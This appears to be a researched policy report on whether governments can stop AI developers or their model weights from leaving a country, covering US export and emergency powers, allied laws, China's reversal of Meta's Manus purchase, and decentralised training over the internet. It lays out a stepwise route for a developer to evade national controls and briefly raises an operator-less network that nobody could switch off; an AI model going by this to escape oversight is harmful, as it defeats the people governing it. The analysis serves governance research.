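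However, three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. A developer worth over a trillion dollars could ask a court to apply the same doctrine to an order that kept it from moving to Canada.

### Secrecy orders and the Defense Production Act

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret. An inventor who publishes it anyway can go to prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device, and officials withdrew it within months, after protests. The power depends on a patent application, so developers can avoid a secrecy order by not applying. They already keep their weights and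 many of their training methods as trade secrets.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct how companies allocate services and facilities for national defence and require them to put government orders first. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The government could similarly order a departing developer to keep serving the military from American data centres. An order to stay in the country would be harder to justify, because the act concerns supply. According to Redwood Research, the sections that allowed the government to seize a company's property have expired.

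Another part of the same act lets the president block foreign takeovers after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The review usually takes up to about four months. In March 2018 Trump stopped Broadcom from buying the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Broadcom was then based in Singapore and was a few weeks from completing a move to the United States.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) would probably have jurisdiction if Anthropic merged with a foreign company large enough to end its American tax residence. It might not have jurisdiction over a simple share swap that left the same American investors in control.

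### What officials cannot easily stop

Officials can hold a shipment of chips at a port and tell a bank to freeze a transfer, but they can't hold a file of model weights in the same way, because an employee can copy it abroad before any letter from them arrives. They could still require the developer to get a licence before sending that copy on to another country.

US citizens are generally free to leave the country. The Supreme Court has treated foreign travel as a constitutional liberty since 1958, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts ordinary travel transactions. But in 1981 the court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing undercover agents. The government would find it much harder to justify revoking the passport of an engineer who only wanted to work in Toronto.

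Foreign staff have less protection, because immigration law lets officials prevent some non-citizens from leaving. In 1950 they stopped Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, and kept him in the country for five years. He then went to China and led its missile programme.

The EAR also covers technology that people carry in their heads. If BIS had put a training method on the control list, an engineer who explained it to colleagues in London would be exporting it. But the Diffusion Rule listed the weights and not the know-how used to produce them. Even if a method were controlled, prosecutors would struggle to separate it from an engineer's general skill.

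Most of these powers do not apply to a company that foreigners set up abroad with their own money until it needs American chips. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in some foreign AI developers, but only those connected to China.

### Powers in allied countries

In 2025, a Dutch minister came close to forbidding a company to leave. The government feared that the technology and production of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, would move out of Europe. On 30 September the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for emergencies that threaten the supply of essential goods. His order barred Nexperia from moving assets, intellectual property or operations for a year without permission. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive.

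China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The Netherlands could freeze a company quickly but struggled to withstand the retaliation. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat model weights as goods under the 1952 law.

Under South Korea's industrial technology law, a company that wants to export a designated "national core technology" needs government approval if the state helped pay for the research. Otherwise, it must notify the government, which can still intervene. In 2017 LG Display waited about five months for permission to use its screen technology in a new factory in Guangzhou, and the government attached conditions.

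Taiwan's National Security Act punishes people who steal trade secrets in core technologies for use abroad. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three engineers with taking secrets about the most advanced manufacturing process at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, to help a Japanese supplier. The offence requires a theft, so it would not stop a company from moving its own technology.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block acquisitions of companies or assets, including intellectual property. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. A British developer that only hired people and rented computers abroad would not fall under the act, but one that transferred its weights to a new foreign owner might.

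### A gradual departure

A developer could also leave over several years, in steps that each look like ordinary business. The table shows these steps for an American company that moves to London and then trains its models in Norway.

| Step | Position in December 2026 | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hire researchers in London | Lawful | Very little |
| Share code and methods with them | An export, but normally one that needs no licence | Add the methods to the control list |
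| Rent a Norwegian data centre | Lawful for an ordinary customer | Tighten chip licensing |
| Copy the current weights to Norway | Lawful | Impose a licence requirement by letter |
| Train the next model in Norway | Lawful, and the weights are not an American export | Revive the 2025 rule on weights trained abroad |
| Put a foreign parent on top | Lawful unless a foreign buyer gains control | Block the takeover, or use IEEPA |

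A letter would be most effective before the fourth step, while every copy of the weights is still in the United States. But officials would have little reason to send one then, because developers also store weights abroad to serve foreign customers. Officials might recognise a departure only at the fifth or sixth step, when a subsidiary already had a frontier model that had never been in America. By then, their leverage would be limited to the company's need for new chips and American customers, and any executives still living in California.

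The developer would also have to avoid breaking unpublished rules while negotiating with its future host. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, so developers could not tell whether it stopped them from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Questions no court has answered

Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer of Anthropic with programmers in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the powers granted by ECRA and IEEPA (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). The case might have settled some of these points, but Legion dropped it in July, after the government lifted the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

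No court has decided whether weights are "technology" under ECRA, which defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Courts also haven't decided whether weights are "informational materials" under IEEPA, or whether either statute lets the president stop an American company from moving to an allied country.

The government might be able to stop a developer from leaving without winning these arguments. Wilfully violating an export control can bring up to 20 years in prison, so executives have a strong reason to obey first and sue afterwards. The June directive ended after 18 days without a court ruling. Even if a developer eventually won, it could spend months in court while its chips aged and its rivals trained newer models.

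## How China reversed the move of Manus to Singapore

In April 2026 China used its legal powers to order Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore the year before. Meta complied, and by October Manus had new Chinese funding and was hiring for the Chinese market. Manus sells an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company relies mainly on models that other companies trained, so it had no frontier weights to take abroad.

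### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, Manus's parent company, in 2022. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It released Manus on 6 March 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's success had set off a search for the next Chinese AI star. People resold invitation codes for tens of thousands of yuan. At the end of April, Butterfly Effect raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million. Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led the round.

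Manus moved to Singapore in June 2025, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. It dismissed most of its staff in China and stopped serving customers there. According to 宋 (2026), in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, the Chinese team had about 120 people before the move, and a core group of just over 40 remained.

The legal part of the move was easier because a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., already existed. Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots* gives the company's registration number, and the first four digits show that Singapore issued it in 2023.

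### Why Manus moved

American rules made it awkward to be a Chinese AI company. The US Treasury, which restricts American investment in some of them, reportedly questioned Benchmark about its stake in Manus. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and Manus needed models of that quality to run its agent. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* says the move gave Manus access to both American venture money and American models. The claim about venture money is doubtful because Benchmark invested about two months before the move, although a plan to leave China may have reassured the firm.

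US limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies gave Manus another reason to leave, but probably a weaker one, because a company that pays to use other developers' models needs few advanced chips of its own.

Founders also hoped to avoid Chinese interference. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) describes "Singapore-washing" as a way for Chinese start-ups to keep both Beijing and Washington at a distance. Singapore suits this purpose because it is friendly with both governments, many people there speak Mandarin, and foreign investors know its courts. The clothing retailer Shein, which began in Nanjing, had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. But its suppliers were still in China, and it reportedly still sought Beijing's approval to list its shares abroad.

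### The sale to Meta and the order to undo it

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the undisclosed price at about $2 billion, and other reports put it at up to $3 billion. By then, Manus's sales were running at $100 million a year. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. The sale closed within days, and Meta began to integrate the business, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

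On 8 January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that it would assess the purchase, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. A ministry spokesman said that companies had to follow Chinese law when investing abroad, exporting technology, sending data out of the country or selling themselves to foreign buyers. In late March, the press reported that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said he was not aware of this, and the government has never publicly confirmed it.

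On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, published the decision in a single sentence. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The NDRC gave no reasons. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

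### How Meta and Manus separated

Meta had maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", but it did not publicly fight the order. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

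The founders' earlier investors bought the company back instead. People close to Manus told the business magazine Caixin that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and others had paid Meta $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). If that is right, Meta recovered most or all of its money. Caixin does not name Benchmark among the buyers. *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* (晓静, 2026) notes that Manus had not disclosed its new ownership or how it and Meta had divided their intellectual property.

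On 23 and 24 August Manus deleted data that some users had generated since the day of the sale, after giving them time to copy it. It said this was necessary to comply with rules in certain jurisdictions, but did not name the rules. Manus became independent again on 1 September, with Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao back in charge, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Neither the company nor the government appears to have said where the three founders now live, or whether any of them is still barred from leaving China.

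Manus has since rebuilt some of what it gave up when it moved. On 28 September it announced that it was assembling a team to make products for China and working with Chinese model developers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million, in a round led by two Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*.

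Manus still has a Singapore base and sells to foreign customers. Entrevue's *Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* relays a June report that the company was considering a joint venture registered in China, which could make a Hong Kong listing easier. According to the same report, Manus had annualized sales of nearly $500 million, so the business had evidently survived months of uncertainty.

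### The laws China used and could have used

China had at least four legal tools, and the government has confirmed using only the first.

| Tool | What it controls | Part in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | Foreign purchases of Chinese businesses in sensitive fields | The order of 27 April |
| Catalogue of restricted technology exports | Transfers of listed technology abroad, including through investment | The Commerce Ministry raised technology exports; no finding published |
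| Data-transfer rules | Personal and "important" data leaving China | The ministry raised data exports; no finding published |
| Exit bans | People leaving China | Reported by the press, unconfirmed by the government |

The security review measures, in force since 2021, require a foreign investor to file for approval before taking control of a Chinese business in certain fields, including important information technology. If the deal has already closed, the office can order the buyer to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The measures cover the purchase of "domestic enterprises", but Meta had bought a company in Singapore, so lawyers have had to explain how the review could apply.

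Law firms have inferred the reasons for the order, since the NDRC published none. O'Melveny notes that the order says "project" where one would expect a company's name. On one reading, this let officials avoid saying which legal entity Meta had bought and whether it was Chinese. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, an analysis by a Chinese law firm, treats the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as parts of one transaction that moved a Chinese business abroad and into foreign ownership. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) says the office looked beyond the offshore structure to where the technology came from, how the intellectual property had left China, and where the engineering team had worked. That may well be right, but Dechert states it more firmly than the published order supports.

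The export catalogue would have been the more natural tool against the move itself. A company needs a licence to transfer technology restricted by the catalogue out of China, whether it sells the technology or contributes it to a foreign affiliate. China added technology for recommending content to users in August 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, which gave China a say in any sale. It is unclear whether the catalogue covered any of Manus's software. If it did, Manus would have needed a licence to move that software to Singapore, months before Meta bought the company. 宋 argues that Manus built its product from other companies' models and open-source tools, and that competitors could copy the framework fairly easily.

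China's data rules gave Beijing a weaker claim. They require companies that send large amounts of personal data abroad to pass a government security assessment, but Manus had stopped serving China and most of its users were elsewhere.

An exit ban applies to a person rather than a company. Under China's exit and entry law, officials can stop a citizen from leaving the country without a court order if they decide that the departure might harm national security or interests.

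### What Beijing could and could not reach

China's hold on Manus came mostly from its power over the company's founders and investors. The founders were Chinese citizens, and if the reports of exit bans are accurate, some were in China while officials reviewed the sale. Meta had promised that Manus would not operate in China, so it could hardly run the business with leaders who could not leave the country. Several of the main investors were also Chinese and had far more to lose in China than their investment in Manus.

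Meta had its own reasons to comply. Its apps are blocked in China, but Chinese companies that advertise to foreigners paid it about $18 billion in 2024, around 11% of its revenue. The formal penalties for defying the review look mild compared with losing that revenue. CTILS describes an adverse entry in the national credit system and possible joint action by several agencies.

It is less clear how much the company's remaining presence in China mattered. Morgan Lewis says the original Chinese entity had been dissolved, but later press reports still named a Beijing company. Either way, reorganising the company could not change the fact that the technology had come from engineers in China.

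Beijing also could not make Meta's engineers forget what they had learned from Manus. Meta had owned the company for over five months by the time its data firewall became public. China did not close the Singapore company or stop it from serving foreigners. Singapore, however, did not defend Manus strongly. In July, according to a Caixin headline, Singapore said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

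China had also let the company leave in the summer of 2025, with no publicly known objection, and acted only when an American company bought the business. The government's defenders stress this distinction. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, argues that the decision does not stop AI companies from going abroad. If that is the real policy, a founder could still move to Singapore but would need Beijing's consent to sell to Meta. This gives founders limited comfort, since they and their investors expect to be paid through a sale or a foreign listing.

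### The effect on other Chinese founders

Some Chinese founders had cut ties with China more fully before Manus tried to. HeyGen, which makes video-generation software, began in Shenzhen and moved to Los Angeles while it was still small. Such companies attracted less attention from Beijing and left before officials came to regard AI start-ups as national assets.

The order alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to copy Manus, according to Small. Dechert thinks the government published it as a warning to companies cutting their ties to China. Manus is the clearest case of a company turning back, but it is hard to tell how many other moves the order prevented, because founders rarely announce a plan they have dropped.

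Other regulatory changes could also discourage companies from moving abroad. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator is tightening its treatment of "red chip" listings, in which founders hold a Chinese business through an offshore company and list that company in Hong Kong. A start-up that expects to list under stricter rules has less reason to set up a parent company in the Cayman Islands or Singapore. China also issued new rules on outbound investment around the beginning of June, which Caixin discussed as a way to manage the spread of Chinese technology abroad.

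Travel limits on AI staff began before the Manus affair. In early 2025, American newspapers reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These limits make it harder for a team to leave quietly, since founders usually have to travel to meet investors and find an office before moving their staff.

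### How much carries over to the United States

Any large state would have some of China's leverage. The United States could also pressure a foreign buyer that earned money from American customers, and investors with other business in the country. American officials would not necessarily get slower results, since Anthropic obeyed the June directive within hours, while Meta needed months to separate from Manus.

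China and the United States differ mainly in how a company or its staff could resist. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final, so neither Meta nor Manus could ask a court to overturn it. American law also shields a president's decision to block a foreign takeover from most court review, but a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the companies must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence. American engineers are generally free to leave the country, but Manus's founders apparently could not count on being allowed to leave China.

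Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer would be. It had about 40 core staff, rented its models and needed no data centre of its own. It still came back under Chinese influence, which supports the view that a new headquarters alone does not free a company from its home state. But Manus had to stay in business, and its founders wanted to sell it, so the case is weak evidence about a group that intended to publish one set of weights and had no buyer or shareholders to protect.

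## Training a model across borders without moving the company

A group that wanted to publish one set of weights would not have to settle in a single country if it could spread the training across many. In decentralised training, machines in different places train one model together over ordinary internet connections. The best model from the published runs so far roughly matches one that Meta released in 2023, and the networks that trained these models still depended on companies under some government's jurisdiction. These results support a more modest view than Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), which argues that such networks have already answered the doubts about feasibility, cost and scale, and that the winner of the AI race may not be a country at all.

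### Why training needs fast links

A large training run is split among thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes a different batch of text, and computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on that batch. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change, so their copies stay identical. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

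No group of machines can start its next training step until the gradients have been averaged, and a gradient is about as large as the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that servers in one data centre typically exchange tens of gigabytes per second, while machines connected over the internet exchange hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth as much. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters in the ordinary way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

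### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Most attempts to get round this problem build on a Google DeepMind method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each site trained its own copy of the model alone for hundreds of steps, then sent the others only the total change in its weights. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, combined these changes into one update, and every site began the next round from the same new weights.

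Suppose that k sites start a round with weights θ, and that site 1 finishes with θ<sub>1</sub>, site 2 with θ<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The average change is

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ<sub>1</sub>) + (θ − θ<sub>2</sub>) + … + (θ − θ<sub>k</sub>)]

and the simplest outer optimiser sets

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − αΔ

where α controls the size of the update. If two sites start with a weight of 1.00 and finish with 0.90 and 0.94, Δ is 0.08. With α = 1, the new weight is 0.92, which is just the average of the two.

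Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. In the form given by *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025), the optimiser keeps a running total b:

b<sub>new</sub> = μb + Δ

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − α(μb<sub>new</sub> + Δ)

Here μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the influence of earlier rounds fades.

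In the original DiLoCo experiments, models trained across eight sites that synchronised every 500 steps predicted text slightly better than models trained in an ordinary run with the same amount of computing, and the sites sent 500 times less data. The largest model had only 400 million parameters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that later studies have mostly measured how well models predict text, and have seldom tested how well they perform tasks after further training.

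Averaging the sites' copies of the model loses some of what each has learned, because the copies drift apart during each round. The loss grows with the number of sites. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the amount of computing by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

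### An example with 72 billion parameters

A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is 1,152 gigabits, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this size whose sites took about 40 seconds per training step. If the sites had exchanged full updates after every step, their chips would have worked for 40 seconds and then waited 19 minutes, idle about 97% of the time. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips would have worked for five and a half hours between transfers and been idle only about 5% of the time.

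Compression shortens the wait further. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each site sends only the largest changes, to about one weight in 64, after rounding them heavily. It saves what it leaves out and adds it to the next set of changes. With the settings Lidin and colleagues report, an update shrinks to about 2 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over the same connection. The sites could therefore synchronise every 30 steps, so their copies of the model would diverge less.

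Lidin and colleagues say that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. This may be optimistic, because each site had to download updates from up to 20 participants. At 2 gigabytes per update, that would take about ten minutes over the 500-megabit connection they assume. The chips would still have been training about two-thirds of the time, far more than with ordinary training over the internet.

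### The main runs

The table covers four runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. The figures come mainly from Lidin et al. and Avraham et al. The last column uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved sites | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
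| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved sites only | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The start-up Prime Intellect showed with INTELLECT-1 that a ten-billion-parameter model could be trained across continents, with chips working about 82% of the time. The model is now mainly of historical interest, and it was weak for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 32.7%, while Meta's older and smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7%. Epoch AI compares it more favorably, rating it about level with a much smaller Chinese model that came out around the same time and used a similar amount of computing.

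Prime Intellect's later models are weaker evidence that distant machines can train a model from scratch. INTELLECT-2 began with a finished 32-billion-parameter model from another developer and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. This stage suits slow connections because distant machines can generate the attempts separately. More than 800 machines took part. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to where it was trained. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

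Nous Research, another start-up, took a similar path with its Psyche network. The checkpoint of its Consilience model that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. The company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* said that the run had shown what the network could do and that the company would now concentrate on model quality. It moved to smaller experiments and to improving existing models. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes adapting a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model twice, once conventionally and once across 24 Psyche nodes in data centres. The company says the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This is encouraging for decentralised fine-tuning, but ByteDance had already done the expensive part of the training.

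Covenant-72B is the strongest of the four. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Of the six other tests, Covenant-72B was about level or slightly ahead on three and clearly behind on three. Newer training data may explain some of its success. The more serious limitation is that the comparison models are old. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, and Lidin and colleagues don't report results for any leading model from 2026. OpenAI had already reported MMLU scores of 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023.

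Pluralis-8B is smaller than Covenant-72B, but closer to ordinary people pooling their machines. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, because every site held a full copy of the model. Pluralis Research instead divided its model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so a consumer graphics card was enough. The machines passed compressed intermediate results to each other. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63% as efficient as one in a data centre, and that the final model predicted text almost as well as one they trained centrally for comparison. A related method in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) also reduced the memory each machine needed, and matched central training for models of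 up to nine billion parameters.

The record for size is in dispute. After the publicity about Covenant-72B, 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with China Mobile, a Chinese telecoms company. It said it was retraining the model and would publish the weights when it finished. Outsiders can't compare the result with Covenant-72B until the company publishes them.

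### How far the networks could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs. The computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

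Epoch AI doubts that growth will last that long. It thinks developers could combine existing techniques to train at frontier scale over the internet, but are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. It draws a comparison with Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that at its peak could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, roughly as many as developers used for GPT-4. A more generous comparison is the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could pay for a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

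Bitcoin probably overstates how many machines open-weights training could attract, because each miner earns coins that it can sell. People who train a model and give it away have nothing left to sell, so someone has to pay them in advance. Pluralis Research's solution is to keep the weights divided among the contributors, who could then share the model's income. That might attract more machines, but it depends on not publishing the weights.

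The 2026 runs also show no sign of growing 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is still within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest runs in December 2025. Pluralis-8B used about a twentieth as much. Fair Observer says that run used thousands of chips, but Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributing machines.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about regulators' prospects. Extrapolating far beyond any published training run, Rahman concludes that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed computing threshold unless governments combine chip tracking with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. They disagree less about the technology than about who would use it. Epoch AI considers small companies and volunteers, who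 lack chips, while Rahman considers a rich developer with a strong reason to avoid the rules.

### Who remains within a state's reach

Ten governments may each have power over part of a training run spread over ten countries, but perhaps none of them could stop the whole run alone. The Covenant-72B run kept a few more participants active than it needed, so that others could quickly replace any that dropped out. A government that ordered its residents to leave such a network would slow it in proportion to the share of suitable chips in its territory. That share could be very large for the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips.

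The people who organise these runs are easier to find than the participants. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for training without a central coordinator, and in 2025 they found that no system had fully achieved it. The newer runs also had coordinators:

- Covenant AI's system used a validator, a program that scored each participant's work and decided whose updates to include. Participants exchanged those updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company.
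- Pluralis Research ran a gatekeeper that admitted machines and assigned them to parts of the model. Its servers also monitored the run and saved copies of the model as it trained.
- Nous Research screened the companies that supplied computing to its test network, according to Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, though it planned to open the network to anyone later.

A government could order any of these companies to stop if it had jurisdiction over them. It could also pressure their investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital. Covenant-72B paid its participants through a blockchain, and those who wanted dollars would presumably have to sell their rewards on an exchange that follows financial rules.

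Blockchain software can keep running after its developers give up control of it, as Tornado Cash did. But the software behind Covenant-72B and Psyche only coordinates the training, which runs on chips that people own and pay to power, and a government could pursue those people. Unpaid enthusiasts with consumer chips would be much harder to pursue, as volunteer cryptographers were in the 1990s, but so far they have helped train only small models.

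An export licence requirement could apply during training as well as at the end. Every site in the Covenant-72B run held the whole model, so an American participant that sent updates to foreign sites would be helping to give them the current weights. Present US rules exclude models whose weights are public. If the government removed that exclusion, Americans could not join a run open to anyone in the world without risking a violation. Pluralis Research divided the model between machines, and no regulator has yet had to decide whether part of a model counts as its weights.

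Training across borders would do little to help a frontier developer escape national controls. Large companies can already train one model across several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could link about a dozen sites over thousands of kilometres to secure enough electricity. But the company would own or rent all of the sites, and its home government could still give it orders. If the United States required a licence for weights, a developer training in both Texas and Norway would need permission each time it synchronised the two sites.

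### What governance papers propose

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training moves the computing without reducing how much of it a developer needs. They suggest that the controls give more weight to chips' memory speed and to the equipment that connects chips inside a server. They also want cloud companies to check their customers and share information, so that a developer can't hide one large run by dividing it among several providers. These checks would work much better against runs like Covenant-72B, whose participants need powerful servers, than against a network of gaming computers.

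*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports doubts about another proposal, to restrict fast networking equipment, because newer training methods need much less of it. It also discusses the sceptic Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so a government could control it as a general capability only by controlling all distributed computing. This is a good objection to any plan to stop all decentralised training, but it is less convincing for the largest models, which still need scarce chips that only a few companies make.

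Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene in these networks if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime. They add that such networks could allow training on private data without moving it and limit the power of the largest companies. They are more worried about a future network that both trains and runs powerful models with no operator, because nobody could switch it off.

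### What a network could produce now

A decentralised network can now train a model of about 70 billion parameters from scratch, using around 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, to roughly the standard of a good open-weight model from 2023. It can also adapt a stronger model that someone else has published. It can't yet train anything close to the models that a government would be most likely to restrict. The Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 200 times the computing used for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B's participants processed about 160,000 tokens a second, based on the paper's figures for batch size and timing, and at that pace they would need about 45 years to reach the threshold.

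The chips in Tencent's rental deal could do the same work in about three months. A group with a billion dollars would therefore rent data-centre capacity, and would use a decentralised network only if no country would host the run. It would then probably struggle to find enough participants with advanced chips, since governments that refused to host the run could also tell their companies not to join it.

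This assessment would change if a published decentralized run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations produced a model that matched one trained centrally in the same year with similar compute. If growth of 20 times a year resumed from Covenant-72B, a network would reach that level in spring 2027 and 10<sup>26</sup> around the start of 2028. It would matter even more if a network finished a large run after losing its coordinator or its American participants partway through.
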